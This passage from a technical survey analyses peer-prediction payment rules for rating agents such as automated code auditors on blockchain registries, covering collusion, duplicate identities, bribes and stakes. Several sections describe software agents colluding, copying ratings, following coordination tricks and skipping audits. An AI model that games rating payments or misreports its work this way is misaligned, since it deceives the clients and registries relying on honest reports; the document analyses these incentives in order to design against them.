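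If everyone always says "worked", the reports match whether they concern the same auditor or different ones, so everyone earns zero. A client that does this alone also earns zero on average ($0.55-0.55$). The contract doesn't need the numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 as inputs.

The rule also works when failures are rare. If 90% of auditors are good, a client that has seen a failure expects a peer to report "failed" about the same auditor with a probability of only 0.34, so it would earn more by lying under output agreement. But 0.34 is higher than the 0.25 for an auditor picked at random, so under this rule the client earns 0.09 on average by telling the truth and loses 0.09 by lying.

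A client's strategy can be summed up in one number, $\kappa$, which is the chance that it says "worked" after a success minus the chance that it says "worked" after a failure. This is 1 for an honest client, 0 for one that doesn't look and −1 for one that reverses every report. With half of all auditors good, the average payment is

$$0.125\,\kappa_A\,\kappa_B.$$

Rater A does best by reporting honestly as long as rater B's reports are at least somewhat honest. Both earn the most when they both report honestly or both reverse their answers, and every other combination of strategies earns them less. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) calls Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism strongly truthful, provided there are only two answers and every pair of raters has positively correlated signals.

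If judging an auditor takes effort that a client values at one dollar, the contract has to multiply the payments by 8. With each payment, the client then loses 8 dollars, gets nothing or gains 8 dollars, so clients again need deposits.

### Correlated agreement

Exact matching can reward a false report when there are more than two answers. Suppose clients rate work as "poor", "good" or "excellent". They see these levels 20%, 40% and 40% of the time with a good auditor, and 70%, 20% and 10% of the time with a bad one. A client that saw "good" work earns 0.033 on average by reporting "good", but 0.05 by reporting "excellent". Both answers are evidence of a good auditor, but "excellent" is stronger evidence.

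Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solve this with **correlated agreement**, which changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers, take the probability that two clients give them about the same auditor, and subtract the probability that they give them about different auditors:

| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
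| Poor | +0.0625 | −0.025 | −0.0375 |
| Good | −0.025 | +0.01 | +0.015 |
| Excellent | −0.0375 | +0.015 | +0.0225 |

The contract now treats two answers as matching if their entry is positive, and the rest of the rule is unchanged. "Good" therefore matches "excellent", and honest clients earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.125.

A client that saw "good" work now earns 0.083 whether it says "good" or "excellent", so it has no reason to exaggerate or to be precise. Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that skips looking at the work. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021), honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns of the table have the same pattern of signs. This table doesn't meet that condition,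 because the rows for "good" and "excellent" have the same pattern.

Correlated agreement needs only two raters and two tasks, but the contract needs the signs as input. Shnayder and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the signs from reports on many tasks, with a guarantee that holds up to a small error. On a registry full of automated ratings, those reports may be a poor basis for the estimates. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts the approach to federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

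### Paying for shared information

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) restates a more general principle proposed by Kong and Schoenebeck. The contract pays each rater according to how much its reports reveal about the other rater's reports. The measure of this information must be zero if the reports are unrelated. It must also satisfy the **data processing inequality**, meaning a rater can't increase it by distorting its own observations. Any lie is such a distortion, so no rater gains by lying.

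The best-known measure is Shannon's mutual information. In the two-answer example, it is 0.032 for two honest clients, using natural logarithms, and falls to 0.011 if one of them hides half of the failures it sees.

No payment rule that uses a fixed number of tasks has an average payment exactly equal to Shannon mutual information. With four tasks, for example, the average payment is a sum of products of at most four probabilities, while Shannon's formula contains logarithms. A contract can estimate mutual information from many reports, but the guarantee then becomes approximate.

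### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that avoids this problem. With two possible answers, both clients rate the same four auditors:

1. The contract divides the auditors into two pairs.
2. For each pair, it counts how often both clients said "worked" ($n_{ww}$), how often both said "failed" ($n_{ff}$), and how often they disagreed in each direction ($n_{wf}$ and $n_{fw}$).
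3. It calculates the determinant $D=n_{ww}n_{ff}-n_{wf}n_{fw}$ for each pair.
4. It pays both clients $D_1\times D_2$.

If the clients agree that one auditor in each pair worked and the other failed, both determinants and the payment are 1. If a client says "worked" about every auditor, both determinants are 0.

In the example, the average payment is

$$0.125^2\,\kappa_A^2\,\kappa_B^2.$$

Because of the squares, A does best by being honest even if B reverses all its reports, whereas the simpler rule would then pay A more for reversing its reports too. Kong calls this **dominant truthfulness**, meaning that no strategy pays a rater more than honesty, whatever the others do, as long as each rater uses the same strategy on every task.

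| Mechanism | Tasks needed | What the contract must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 2 | That signals are positively correlated | Strongly truthful, for two answers |
| Correlated agreement | 2 | Which answers tend to occur together | Informed truthful |
| Shannon mutual information | No fixed number | Nothing | Dominantly truthful only in the limit |
| Determinant | 2 per possible answer | Nothing | Dominantly truthful |

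The stronger guarantee makes payments much more variable. Honest clients earn 0.0156 on average for four reviews, so the contract must multiply the payments by 256 to cover effort worth 4 dollars. A client then has about a 4% chance of winning 256 dollars and a 3% chance of losing as much, and otherwise gets nothing.

Aznag and colleagues reduce the swings by averaging over every way of dividing the auditors into pairs. This lowers the standard deviation from 67 to 49 dollars, which is still a lot for reviewing four 10-dollar audits. An honest client would average the same 4 dollars, but would win about 171 dollars 6% of the time and lose about 85 dollars 8% of the time.

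### The smallest number of tasks

Aznag and colleagues prove that when the number of tasks is fixed at three or fewer, the only measure with these properties is one that is always zero. With two possible answers per task, the determinant measure is the only nonzero one for four or five tasks, up to a constant multiple, but there are others for six tasks.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends this to any number of answers. If both raters choose among $n$ answers, $2n$ tasks are necessary and sufficient. Two clients that rate auditors from one to five stars would need to have rated ten of the same auditors, or 202 if they used whole-number ratings from 0 to 100.

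If the raters use different scales, the one with the finer scale earns nothing on average under any such rule. This could happen on ERC-8004 registries, where one client can give a star rating and another can give a 1 for "yes".

The determinant can also be zero when honest reports are informative. In the example with "poor", "good" and "excellent", auditors are either good or bad, so the three-by-three table of probabilities has rank at most two and its determinant is zero. Honest clients would earn nothing on average, however many auditors they had in common. A registry that uses the determinant mechanism should therefore ask a yes-or-no question.

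Aznag and colleagues avoid some of these limits by letting the number of tasks vary. Under one of their rules, both clients keep rating auditors until A repeats its first answer. A earns 1 if B gave the same answer about the first and last auditors, and loses 1 if B gave the same answer about the first two. With two possible answers, the rule takes three auditors on average. It detects any correlation between the reports and works when the raters use different scales.

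They also give a faster rule for questions with many possible answers, which needs three tasks on average however many answers there are. It sometimes pays more the longer A takes to repeat its first answer, so A can earn more by avoiding that answer. This would be a bad rule for software agents, because they can keep avoiding an answer without getting bored.

### Raters who see all the tasks first

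Kong's guarantee assumes that a rater treats each task separately. In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) considers a rater that looks at all its observations before reporting, as a teacher might to avoid failing everyone. He proves that honesty is still a best response under the determinant mechanism if the other raters treat each task separately, so honest reporting remains an equilibrium.

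But honest reporting is no longer the most profitable strategy. In Frongillo's example, two raters always see the same thing, and each answer is equally likely. They earn 0.25 on average if both are honest, but 1 every time if both ignore what they saw and report "worked, failed, worked, failed". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has the same weakness. Two clients that report "worked" for auditor 512 and "failed" for auditor 640 without checking either earn 1 on auditor 512, eight times the honest average.

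### Raters who don't just want the highest average

A badge for scores above a threshold can make lying worthwhile even when honesty earns the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any score as lying does. This property, which they call stochastically dominant truthfulness, makes honesty best for every rater that prefers higher scores.

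Correlated agreement doesn't have this property. If clients A and B have rated the same two auditors and the contract averages A's scores for both, an honest A gets the lowest possible score, −1, about 7% of the time, while an A that always reports "worked" always gets zero. A client that would lose its badge for a negative score is therefore better off reporting "worked" every time without checking.

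One remedy, proposed by Miller and colleagues, is to turn each score into a lottery ticket. A score of −1 never wins, 0 wins half the time and 1 always wins. An honest client then wins 56% of the time and one that doesn't look wins 50% of the time, so any client that prefers winning will be honest. But a single win or loss is weak evidence of a client's effort. With more tasks, the contract can divide them into separate groups, issue a ticket for each group and average the results, though only about a quarter of the tasks then help to detect effort under correlated agreement.

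Zhang, Pennock and colleagues also propose **enforced agreement**, which fixes in advance how often each answer must appear. Suppose a client rates 20 auditors and the contract requires 10 of each answer. If the client says "worked" 14 times, the contract changes four of those reports, chosen at random, to "failed" and then counts the matches with a peer's reports. An honest client can expect about 11.5 matches in this case, compared with 10 if it had said "worked" every time.

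This provably makes honesty stochastically dominant if there are two possible answers and a peer is more likely to report each answer when the rater has seen that answer too. The required numbers don't have to reflect how often auditors actually do well. With more than two answers, the guarantee is weaker and the contract needs information about how the answers relate.

The experiments simulated 50 workers who each judged 50 of 500 tasks, with five workers per task. The correlations between raters came from real labels, including people's judgements of whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Enforced agreement combined with a bonus for high scores was the cheapest way to get a given level of effort. The workers' response to the payments was also simulated, so this doesn't show that real people or agents would work harder.

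### Paying for rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks raters to rank items instead of scoring them. For every pair of items, a rater gains a point if a peer puts the two in the same order and loses one if the peer reverses them. Two clients that rank the same four auditors have six pairs to compare, so if they disagree on one, each earns $5-1=4$ points.

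This is output agreement again, but it works better for comparisons. A client that starts with no reason to prefer either of two auditors, and then finds one better, should expect its peers to find the same.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is stochastically dominant if the items look alike in advance, raters judge all items by the same standard, and each rater is more likely to see two items in their true order than in reverse. The result allows some raters to be more accurate than others. They extend it to tiers of fixed sizes and to raters who each rank only some of the items, provided the contract compares each rater with one random peer.

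In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest reports earned more than random ones at every point of the distribution. Real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which may not satisfy the assumptions, usually earned more than random rankings, but not at every point.

This would suit a registry where one client gives stars and another gives ratings out of 100, since both imply a ranking. But a client that receives "no flaws found" from four auditors may have no basis for ranking them, and the main theorems assume no ties.

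Raters who all submit the same fixed ranking still get the highest possible payment. Chen and colleagues suggest showing each rater the items under random labels, and prove that honesty then pays more than any other combination of strategies except reversing every ranking. A registry can't easily randomize labels because a client has to know which auditor it hired. Raters can also coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to check, such as the institution of a paper's author. Chen and colleagues consider this a major limitation.

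### Written reviews

A written review may contain more information than a rating, but two clients rarely write the same sentence. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how well one review predicts another.

Suppose client B writes that an audit missed a bug in the withdrawal function. Before reading A's review, the model gives this text a probability of 2%. If A mentioned trouble with withdrawals, the probability might rise to 20%, and A would earn $\ln(0.20/0.02)\approx 2.3$. If A wrote only "great service", the probability might fall to 1%, and A would lose about 0.7. Real probabilities for whole reviews are far smaller, but the contract uses only their ratio.

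The language model replaces the common prior, having learned from a vast amount of text how opinions relate. Lu and colleagues prove that honest effort is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough. In one version, the model also reads a synopsis of the item, such as an auditor's own profile, before making either prediction. Raters then get less credit for what anyone could have written from the synopsis.

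The method was tested on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and on peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR. On the ICLR data, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4 reviews, which scored higher than GPT-3.5 reviews. These are old models, and the gap may be smaller or absent with current ones.

Xu, Lu and colleagues later used a similar estimate to compare language models as reviewers in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024). They found that this estimate was harder to manipulate by rephrasing or lengthening a review than scores that a language model assigns directly.

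On an open protocol, someone has to choose the model and run it outside the contract. Raters would need to trust that party or get evidence of what it ran. Raters could also try to write text that misleads the model.

### What a registry would have to provide

All these methods assume the tasks they compare look alike in advance, but on a registry, anyone can see an auditor's record. Suppose clients think auditor 512, which has a strong record, is 90% likely to be good, and auditor 640, which is new, is 50% likely to be good. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a client that saw a failure by auditor 512 loses 0.11 on average if it reports the failure ($0.34-0.45$) and gains 0.11 if it lies ($0.66-0.55$). To avoid this, the contract would have to compare agents with similar records and kinds of work.

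The mechanism also can't use another job by the same auditor for the comparison. If both clients' signals depend only on the auditor's quality, their reports match 63% of the time whether they describe the same job or different ones, so an honest client earns zero.

Several clients must also have rated the same agents, but most rated agents on existing registries have ratings from only one address. Even when an agent has several raters, any two of them may have only that agent in common. If 1,000 auditors share the market equally and each client hires five at random, two clients have a 2.5% chance of having any auditor in common. Fewer than one pair of clients in a billion would share the four auditors that the determinant mechanism needs. If only ten auditors shared the market, about one pair in ten would have four in common.

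Raters who do overlap this much may be the least trustworthy, like the nine Ethereum raters with a shared funder.

Finally, clients' signals should be independent of each other, given the quality of the work. If two clients base their reports on how quickly the auditor replied, they will agree more often about the same auditor than about different ones, and the contract will pay them for agreeing.

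A one-off private audit meets these conditions very rarely. The code is secret, so a second client can't judge the same job. It can only hire the same auditor for a different job, and by then the auditor's owner may have changed the model. The methods also don't reward a client that pays for a second audit and discovers a missed flaw. If its peers' reports don't depend on whether the auditor missed anything, this client earns zero on average whatever it reports. That is better than single-task peer prediction, which paid the client more for hiding the flaw, but it doesn't cover the cost of the second audit.

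Data services and other agents that answer thousands of small requests from many clients can meet the conditions more easily. For audits, a registry could create the overlap by paying testers to hire the same auditors. If five testers each tried the same 50 auditors, the audits alone would cost 2,500 dollars.

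## Collusion, duplicate raters and shared errors in peer prediction

A registry that pays five testers to try the same 50 auditors needs to know that the testers report independently. On an open protocol, one owner may control all five wallets. The testers may also be strangers following the same advice on how to earn the most, or agents that send every question to the same language model. In each case, their reports will agree more often than independent reports would, and the multi-task payment rewards agreement.

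Count a report of "worked" as 1 and a report of "failed" as 0. On average, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays raters A and B twice the covariance of their reports $a$ and $b$ about the same auditor:

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)=2\left[P(\text{both say "worked"})-P(a=1)\,P(b=1)\right].$$

For two honest raters in the running example, this is $2\,(0.365-0.55^2)=0.125$. The contract can't detect whether reports vary together because both raters judged the work or for some other reason.

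### Answering by a shared coin

Suppose two raters follow a blog post's advice to say "worked" about every even-numbered auditor and "failed" about every odd-numbered one. They always agree when rating the same auditor, without looking at any work. They earn 1 if the contract compares auditor 512 with auditor 641, and 0 if it compares 512 with 640. Their average is 0.5, four times what honest raters earn.

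Raters who follow the advice earn zero against an honest rater, since the parity of a number is unrelated to quality. If a share $s$ of the pool follows the advice and the contract matches raters at random, a follower earns $0.5s$ on average, which exceeds 0.125 once followers make up more than a quarter of the pool.

Honest raters also earn nothing when the contract matches them with followers, so their average falls to $0.125(1-s)$, and an individual rater earns more by following the advice once $s$ exceeds 20%. When $s$ is between 20% and 25%, each follower would earn less by leaving the group, although all of them would have earned more if the group had never formed.

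The attack violates the usual assumption that each rater uses the same strategy on every task. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) also relies on this assumption to prove that correlated agreement is strongly truthful when there are two possible answers.

The determinant mechanism is even more vulnerable to this attack. Two followers average 0.25 under it, compared with 0.0156 for two honest raters, so the group profits once it exceeds one sixteenth of the pool.

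The followers don't need to communicate with one another. Jurca and Faltings (2009) point out in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that a public blog is enough to coordinate colluders who all use the same strategy. Hiding the auditors' numbers wouldn't help much, because raters could coordinate using the last digit of the payment address instead.

Raters can also use an easily observed signal in place of the coin. Suppose 70% of good auditors and 50% of bad ones reply within a minute, and some raters report "worked" whenever the reply was fast. They earn 0.48 when matched with each other. They also earn 0.05 against honest raters, because speed is weak evidence of quality. They need to make up only about 17% of the pool to earn more than 0.125. Their reviews would look less suspicious than ones based on a coin, because each would seem reasonable, and some of the raters might sincerely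 believe that speed is a sign of good work.

### One evaluation, many copies

An operator with forty identities can evaluate an auditor once, honestly, and post the result from all forty. Two copies always agree about the same auditor. Their reports about different auditors agree 50.5% of the time, like those of any honest raters, so they earn $1-0.505=0.495$. Against an independent honest rater, a copy earns the usual 0.125, because its report is honest. If a share $c$ of its possible peers are other copies, its average is

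$$0.495\,c+0.125\,(1-c)=0.125+0.37\,c.$$

This is above 0.125 for any positive $c$, so copying has no minimum size.

The operator also saves effort. Under the earlier assumptions, judging an auditor costs a client one dollar, and the contract multiplies payments by 8 to cover this. Forty independent clients would earn 40 dollars for 40 dollars of work. If a fifth of each copy's peers are other copies, the operator's forty reports would earn about 64 dollars for one dollar of work.

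Copying breaks the assumption that raters' signals are independent given the quality of the work. If forty raters submit copies of the same rating, the contract pays forty times for one observation.

Copying still gives the registry one honest observation, which the shared coin does not. Apart from the one dollar it saves, the coin pays more than copying only if copies make up over 96% of the pool, so an operator facing honest raters would normally prefer copying. But an operator that owns an auditor may want to lie about that auditor. If it saw a failure, reporting "worked" costs it 0.28 per report against honest peers, but only 0.10 against its own copies telling the same lie. The duplicates also make the lie more visible.

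### Raters built on the same model

Raters can behave like copies of each other without colluding. Suppose many clients use the same language model to judge audits from their reports. If the model rates long reports with many headings too highly, all these clients will overrate the auditors who write them.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two raters' reports among auditors of equal quality. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. Two raters with the usual accuracy then earn

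$$0.125+0.37\,\rho.$$

The first term comes from what both raters know about quality, and the second comes from the errors they share. If $\rho$ is about one third, half of the payment rewards shared errors.

A more accurate rater can also earn less under this payment. Suppose a client uses a different model that reports "worked" for 95% of good auditors and 10% of bad ones, compared with 80% and 30% for everyone else's model, and its errors are independent of theirs. The client earns 0.2125 when matched with any of the others. They earn more than that when matched with each other if $\rho$ exceeds about 0.24. The client would then earn more by switching to the worse model, which would make the pool still more uniform.

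The problem is most serious for the reply "no flaws found". Suppose the raters' model reports "worked" 80% of the time whether an audit was careful or skipped. Honest raters with independent errors would earn zero, as they should. Raters sharing the model earn $0.32\rho$. With $\rho=0.5$ this is 0.16, more than informed and independent raters earn in the original example. Agreement between raters who share the model reflects the model's tendencies and contains no information about the audits.

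Using models from different companies may reduce $\rho$, but probably not to zero, since such models learn from much of the same text. A registry can't calculate $\rho$ from the reports alone, because raters who often agree could be either accurate or making the same mistakes. It would need some auditors of known quality.

In the truth-serum experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues, comparing a single model's responses with one another still made its answers more accurate, which gives some reason for optimism. But they could establish this only because their questions had known answers. The model also deferred to users even though it could often have answered correctly, so the experiment is a poor guide to cases where every response contains the same mistake.

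### Outbidding a bribe

Suppose the new auditor's owner offers a client 5 dollars to hide a failure. The single-task payments need the earlier multiplier of about 78 (5/0.0638) to outweigh this bribe, so an honest report costs 60 dollars on average.

The lowest payment with this multiplier is about 44 dollars, so the contract can subtract 44 dollars from every payment without changing which report is best for the rater. This reduces the average payment to about 16 dollars.

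Jurca and Faltings use linear optimization to find the cheapest payments that cover the cost of reporting and offset the gain from lying. Under their formula for a single peer, two clients of the new auditor get 21.28 dollars each if both say "failed", 18.32 dollars each if both say "worked", and nothing if they disagree. A client that saw a failure expects 12.53 dollars if it reports the failure and 7.53 dollars if it lies, and the 5-dollar difference exactly offsets the bribe. The average payment is 12.33 dollars.

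The contract could recover this cost by charging every rater 12.33 dollars in advance. An honest client would break even on average, but it would lose its whole deposit 37% of the time, because honest clients disagree that often. It would also need another dollar to pay for its effort.

A levy on each audit could supply that dollar, which is a tenth of the price of a 10-dollar job. The levy should go into a common fund, since an auditor that paid its raters directly would choose lenient ones. Readers of the ratings benefit most, but they can read them on a public blockchain without paying. An outside sponsor could subsidize reports instead, but some owners would then hire their own auditors through second wallets to collect the subsidy.

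Deposits don't protect the fund against collusion either. If all clients say "failed", each pays in 12.33 dollars and receives 21.28. The danger grows with the auditor's reputation, because the fund must then pay more for honest reports of failure. For the auditor that everyone considers 90% likely to be good, the same protection requires paying 60 dollars to each of two clients that both say "failed".

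The briber can raise its offer, and on an ERC-8004 registry it can automate the payment. Other contracts can read the stored ratings, so a bribe contract could pay any address that posts a 100 for auditor 512, and neither side would have to trust the other.

### Payments designed against collusion

Comparing each report with three others instead of one reduces the average cost of offsetting a 5-dollar bribe from 12.33 to 7.85 dollars. But Jurca and Faltings prove that the cheapest payments that offset bribes reward clients only when all their reports agree. If all four clients of the new auditor report "failed", each gets about 29 dollars, which gives them an incentive to collude.

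*Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings) illustrates the problem with a plumber. Clients believe there is an 80% chance that he is good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones 15%. A payment scheme that makes honesty worth $1 more than lying pays clients about $1.40 on average if they are honest, but $2.62 if they all complain regardless of the work.

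Their solution is to treat perfect agreement as suspicious. Even good plumbers sometimes disappoint a client, so honest reports should contain some dissent. With four clients, the contract pays for a report when exactly two of the other three agree with it, at $12.37 for a complaint and $6.29 for praise. It also gives a tiny reward to a client that contradicts three unanimous reports, so a client gains by dissenting when the others all agree. This requires at least four reports, and honest clients earn about $1.82 on average. A milder version keeps unanimity as an equilibrium but pays slightly less for it than for honesty, which lowers the average to about $1.30.

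Whether such payments exist depends on who colludes and how:

| Colluders | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| All raters, using the same strategy | Honesty is the only equilibrium of this kind |
| All raters, using different strategies agreed in advance | Other equilibria remain, but none is better for everyone |
| All raters, after sharing what they saw | Nothing |
| At most half of the raters, without side payments | Usually, honesty is best whatever the other colluders do |
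| One owner of several identities | Honesty maximizes the owner's total, if at least one other report is honest |
| All raters, with side payments | Nothing |

To prove the third row, suppose a client already knows that two of the other three reports will be positive. To reward honesty, the contract would have to pay more for praise if the client was satisfied and more for a complaint if it wasn't. It can't do both, because the other three reports are the same in either case.

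The cost of resisting collusion rises with the number of colluders. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 reports. When colluders couldn't share money, resisting them cost almost nothing extra as long as they made up less than a third of the raters, but the cost grew exponentially after that. When more than half of the raters collude, no payment can ensure that honesty is a colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do.

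A single owner of several identities is harder to deter than separate colluders, because it cares only about their total payment. If it holds all four identities in the plumber example, it can complain from three and praise from the fourth. The three complaints earn about 37 dollars together, compared with about 7 dollars for four honest reports. Three separate colluders would have to persuade a fourth to accept almost nothing.

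When some reports come from honest outsiders, suitable payments exist, but they can be very large. Making honesty worth $1 more to an owner of three out of six identities requires individual payments of up to $45.54. For an owner of five out of six, the payments go up to $5,569.

Even these payments don't solve the copying problem, because they are calculated for an owner with five identities who has made five observations and must decide how many to report truthfully. An operator that evaluated the work once and copied the result doesn't fit this model. The contract also needs the raters' prior beliefs and the expected number of colluders as inputs.

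A smart contract can collect a whole group's rewards and divide them for a fraction of a cent on the cheaper networks, so it is no longer safe to assume, as Jurca and Faltings did in 2009, that side payments between strangers are difficult and expensive. Strangers can now coordinate almost as well as one person who owns several wallets, though they may be easier to detect because the payments between them are recorded publicly.

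### How people behaved in "Trick or Treat"

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested Jurca and Faltings's payments on 1,988 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers played children visiting a house on Halloween. Each secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims.

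The probabilities are the same as in the audit example. Half of the houses gave out gummy bears 80% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, with M&M's otherwise. Groups of three or four people played 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. In a fifth version, people played alone for a fixed payment.

| Payment | Games that ended in uninformative agreement | Games that ended in honesty |
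|---|---|---|
| One peer, matching on M&M's pays most | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| One peer, both kinds of match pay the same | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Three peers, unanimity is not an equilibrium | Under 5%, by splitting three to one | None |
| Three peers, unanimity pays $0.15 and honesty $0.50 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |
| Fixed $0.90, playing alone | Not applicable | Two thirds of players were always honest |

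In the first version, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. The second version rewarded both answers equally to make coordination harder. About a third of the players started out honest, but many then noticed that gummy bears were more common and claimed them every time. This let them coordinate without communicating, and in the exit survey some described it as a deliberate plan.

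The payments designed to discourage collusion prevented most of it but didn't produce honesty. When each player was compared with three peers and identical reports from everyone were not an equilibrium, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't make sense of the payment table. Making honesty more profitable than agreement didn't help either. In the versions with peer comparisons for which Gao and colleagues give a figure, between 15% and 20% of players were honest throughout, but it hardly ever happened that everyone in a group was.

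The comparison with fixed payments is only limited evidence against peer prediction, because players received their sweet without any effort and telling the truth was the easiest thing to do. A client paid a fixed amount to review an audit has no reason to read it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that playing repeatedly with the same people may have made coordination easier. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody told the players about the truthful equilibrium, though anyone running a real survey would want to tell participants about it.

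Other experiments have had better results. Gao and colleagues mention a survey by John and colleagues in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a trial of reciprocal scoring, which rewards a group when its median forecast is close to another group's. The 1,284 participants forecast more accurately under this rule than when the researchers simply asked them. But the researchers compared their forecasts with those of a separate team of proven forecasters, not those of ordinary peers who might also have been guessing. The review examined more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because participants don't understand how they are paid.

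Software agents could calculate their expected payments exactly, so confusion would be less of a problem, but they would also find the uninformative equilibria sooner. Jurca and Faltings warned in 2007 that software agents built to maximize their earnings would exploit opportunities to misreport that many people leave unused.

### Blockchain designs and random matching

Infochain, which Goel and colleagues proposed in 2020, brings peer prediction to a blockchain. It puts the payment rule in a smart contract, so raters can check the rule in advance and nobody can withhold their money. Raters post hashes before revealing their reports, which keeps strangers from copying them but doesn't stop an operator from copying its own report across several raters before posting the hashes.

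Random matching is the most common remedy for coordination. The ESP game, in which two people earn points by giving the same label to an image, pairs strangers at random for every image and forbids some obvious words. Random pairing keeps friends from using a code they agreed on in advance, but it doesn't stop everyone from following the same public advice. Jurca and Faltings note that a popular blog could tell players to label every image "a" or "the".

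Random matching also fails if raters on a registry can choose whom to rate, because an operator with 5% of all identities can pick auditors that nobody else has reviewed. Its only peers are then its own copies, and it earns 0.495 per report. If the contract assigned the auditors, the operator would average about 0.14, only slightly more than an honest rater.

Random assignment also makes copying save less effort. Suppose there are 1,000 auditors and each identity must rate 50 of them, chosen at random. Without random assignment, an operator with 40 identities could rate the same 50 auditors from every identity and post 2,000 reports based on 50 evaluations. With it, the operator's identities would be assigned about 870 different auditors. Random assignment could work for services where each request costs a fraction of a cent, but 2,000 audits at 10 dollars each would cost 20,000 dollars.

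A registry can also look for copies. Two independent honest raters with 50 auditors in common should agree on about 63% of them, while exact copies agree on all 50. An operator could avoid detection by changing a random quarter of each copy's reports, so that its copies also agree about 63% of the time. The copies would earn only half as much when scored against honest raters, but they would still be worth running because they take almost no work. The registry would then get worse information than if it had tolerated exact copies.

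Capping the number of paid reports per operator removes the motive for copying, but only if the registry can identify operators. Grouping raters by their first funder is an imperfect way to do this. A less strict rule would let all raters in such a group report but never use one as another's peer. A copy would then earn 0.125 like everyone else, though its operator would still save the work of evaluating. Applying the same rule to raters that use the same model would remove some of the reward for shared errors, but only if the registry could determine which model each rater used.

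## Stakes, juries and occasional checks

Peer prediction works without access to the truth. A registry that can look up the truth occasionally can instead require each agent to put up a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if a check goes against it. A larger stake allows the registry to check less often.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose an agent gains $g$ by cheating on a job, and a check exposes it with probability $p$. It then loses both the gain and its stake $S$. On average, cheating earns $(1-p)g-pS$, which is zero or less if

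$$S\ge\frac{g(1-p)}{p}.$$

With a gain of 50 dollars, the stake must be at least 950 dollars if the chance of exposure is 5%, and at least 1,950 dollars if the chance is 2.5%.

An auditor that skips the work saves 6 dollars of effort, which a contract can't take back. The stake therefore has to be $g/p$, which is $g$ more than in the formula above. If every check revealed whether the auditor had done the work, checking 5% of jobs would require a stake of 120 dollars. But a second audit exposes a skipped one only if the program has a flaw and the second auditor finds it. With the usual numbers, that happens in 27% of checks (0.3 × 0.9), so $p$ is 1.35% and the stake rises to 444 dollars.

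One deposit can cover several open jobs, because an auditor who skips more of them is also more likely to be exposed. For an auditor with 20 open jobs, the stake only has to rise from 444 to about 504 dollars. Deterring theft takes a much larger deposit. If an auditor could steal 20,000 dollars by hiding a flaw and had a 5% chance of exposure, it would take a deposit of 380,000 dollars to deter the theft on a 10-dollar job.

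### What careful auditors lose

A careful auditor misses one flaw in ten. If the second auditor's errors are independent, it finds such a flaw in 2.7% of checks (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9). The contract can't distinguish an honest miss from a skipped audit, so it takes the stake either way. Let $f$ be the chance that a careful auditor loses its stake on a job. The stake must then satisfy

$$S\ge\frac{g}{p-f}.$$

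With 5% of jobs checked, $f$ is 0.135% and the stake is about 494 dollars. A careful auditor then loses 67 cents per job on average, a sixth of its profit.

Checking less often makes the losses rarer and larger but doesn't reduce this average, because $p$ and $f$ fall together and the stake rises to compensate. An auditor with 100 jobs a year would lose 494 dollars about every seven years if the registry checked 5% of jobs, and 2,469 dollars about every 37 years if it checked 1%. A small operator might not survive the larger loss.

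Who gets the forfeited money also matters. A client that received it could profit by hiding an obscure flaw in its own program. If the second auditor received all 494 dollars, it would average 13 dollars per check, more than an audit costs, even if every auditor were careful. A much smaller bounty would stop covering the cost of checking once cheating became rare. Paying checkers a fixed fee from a common fund seems better, but then they can skip the work too.

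To convict an auditor, a checker has to name the faulty line and the input that triggers the flaw, so that others can test the claim. A dishonest checker therefore can't invent a flaw, though it can still take a bribe to overlook one.

### Running the task again

Checking is easiest when a task is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, as is usually true of file conversion. Anyone with the program can then repeat the job and compare results. Xiong and colleagues list re-execution by validators with a stake among the checks that ERC-8004's Validation Registry is designed to record.

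A blockchain is too slow to repeat a long computation, but a **dispute game** lets a smart contract settle a disagreement by running a single step:

1. The agent posts its result and a stake. Anyone who gets a different result can post a stake and challenge it before a deadline.
2. Both sides post a hash of the computer's memory at the halfway point.
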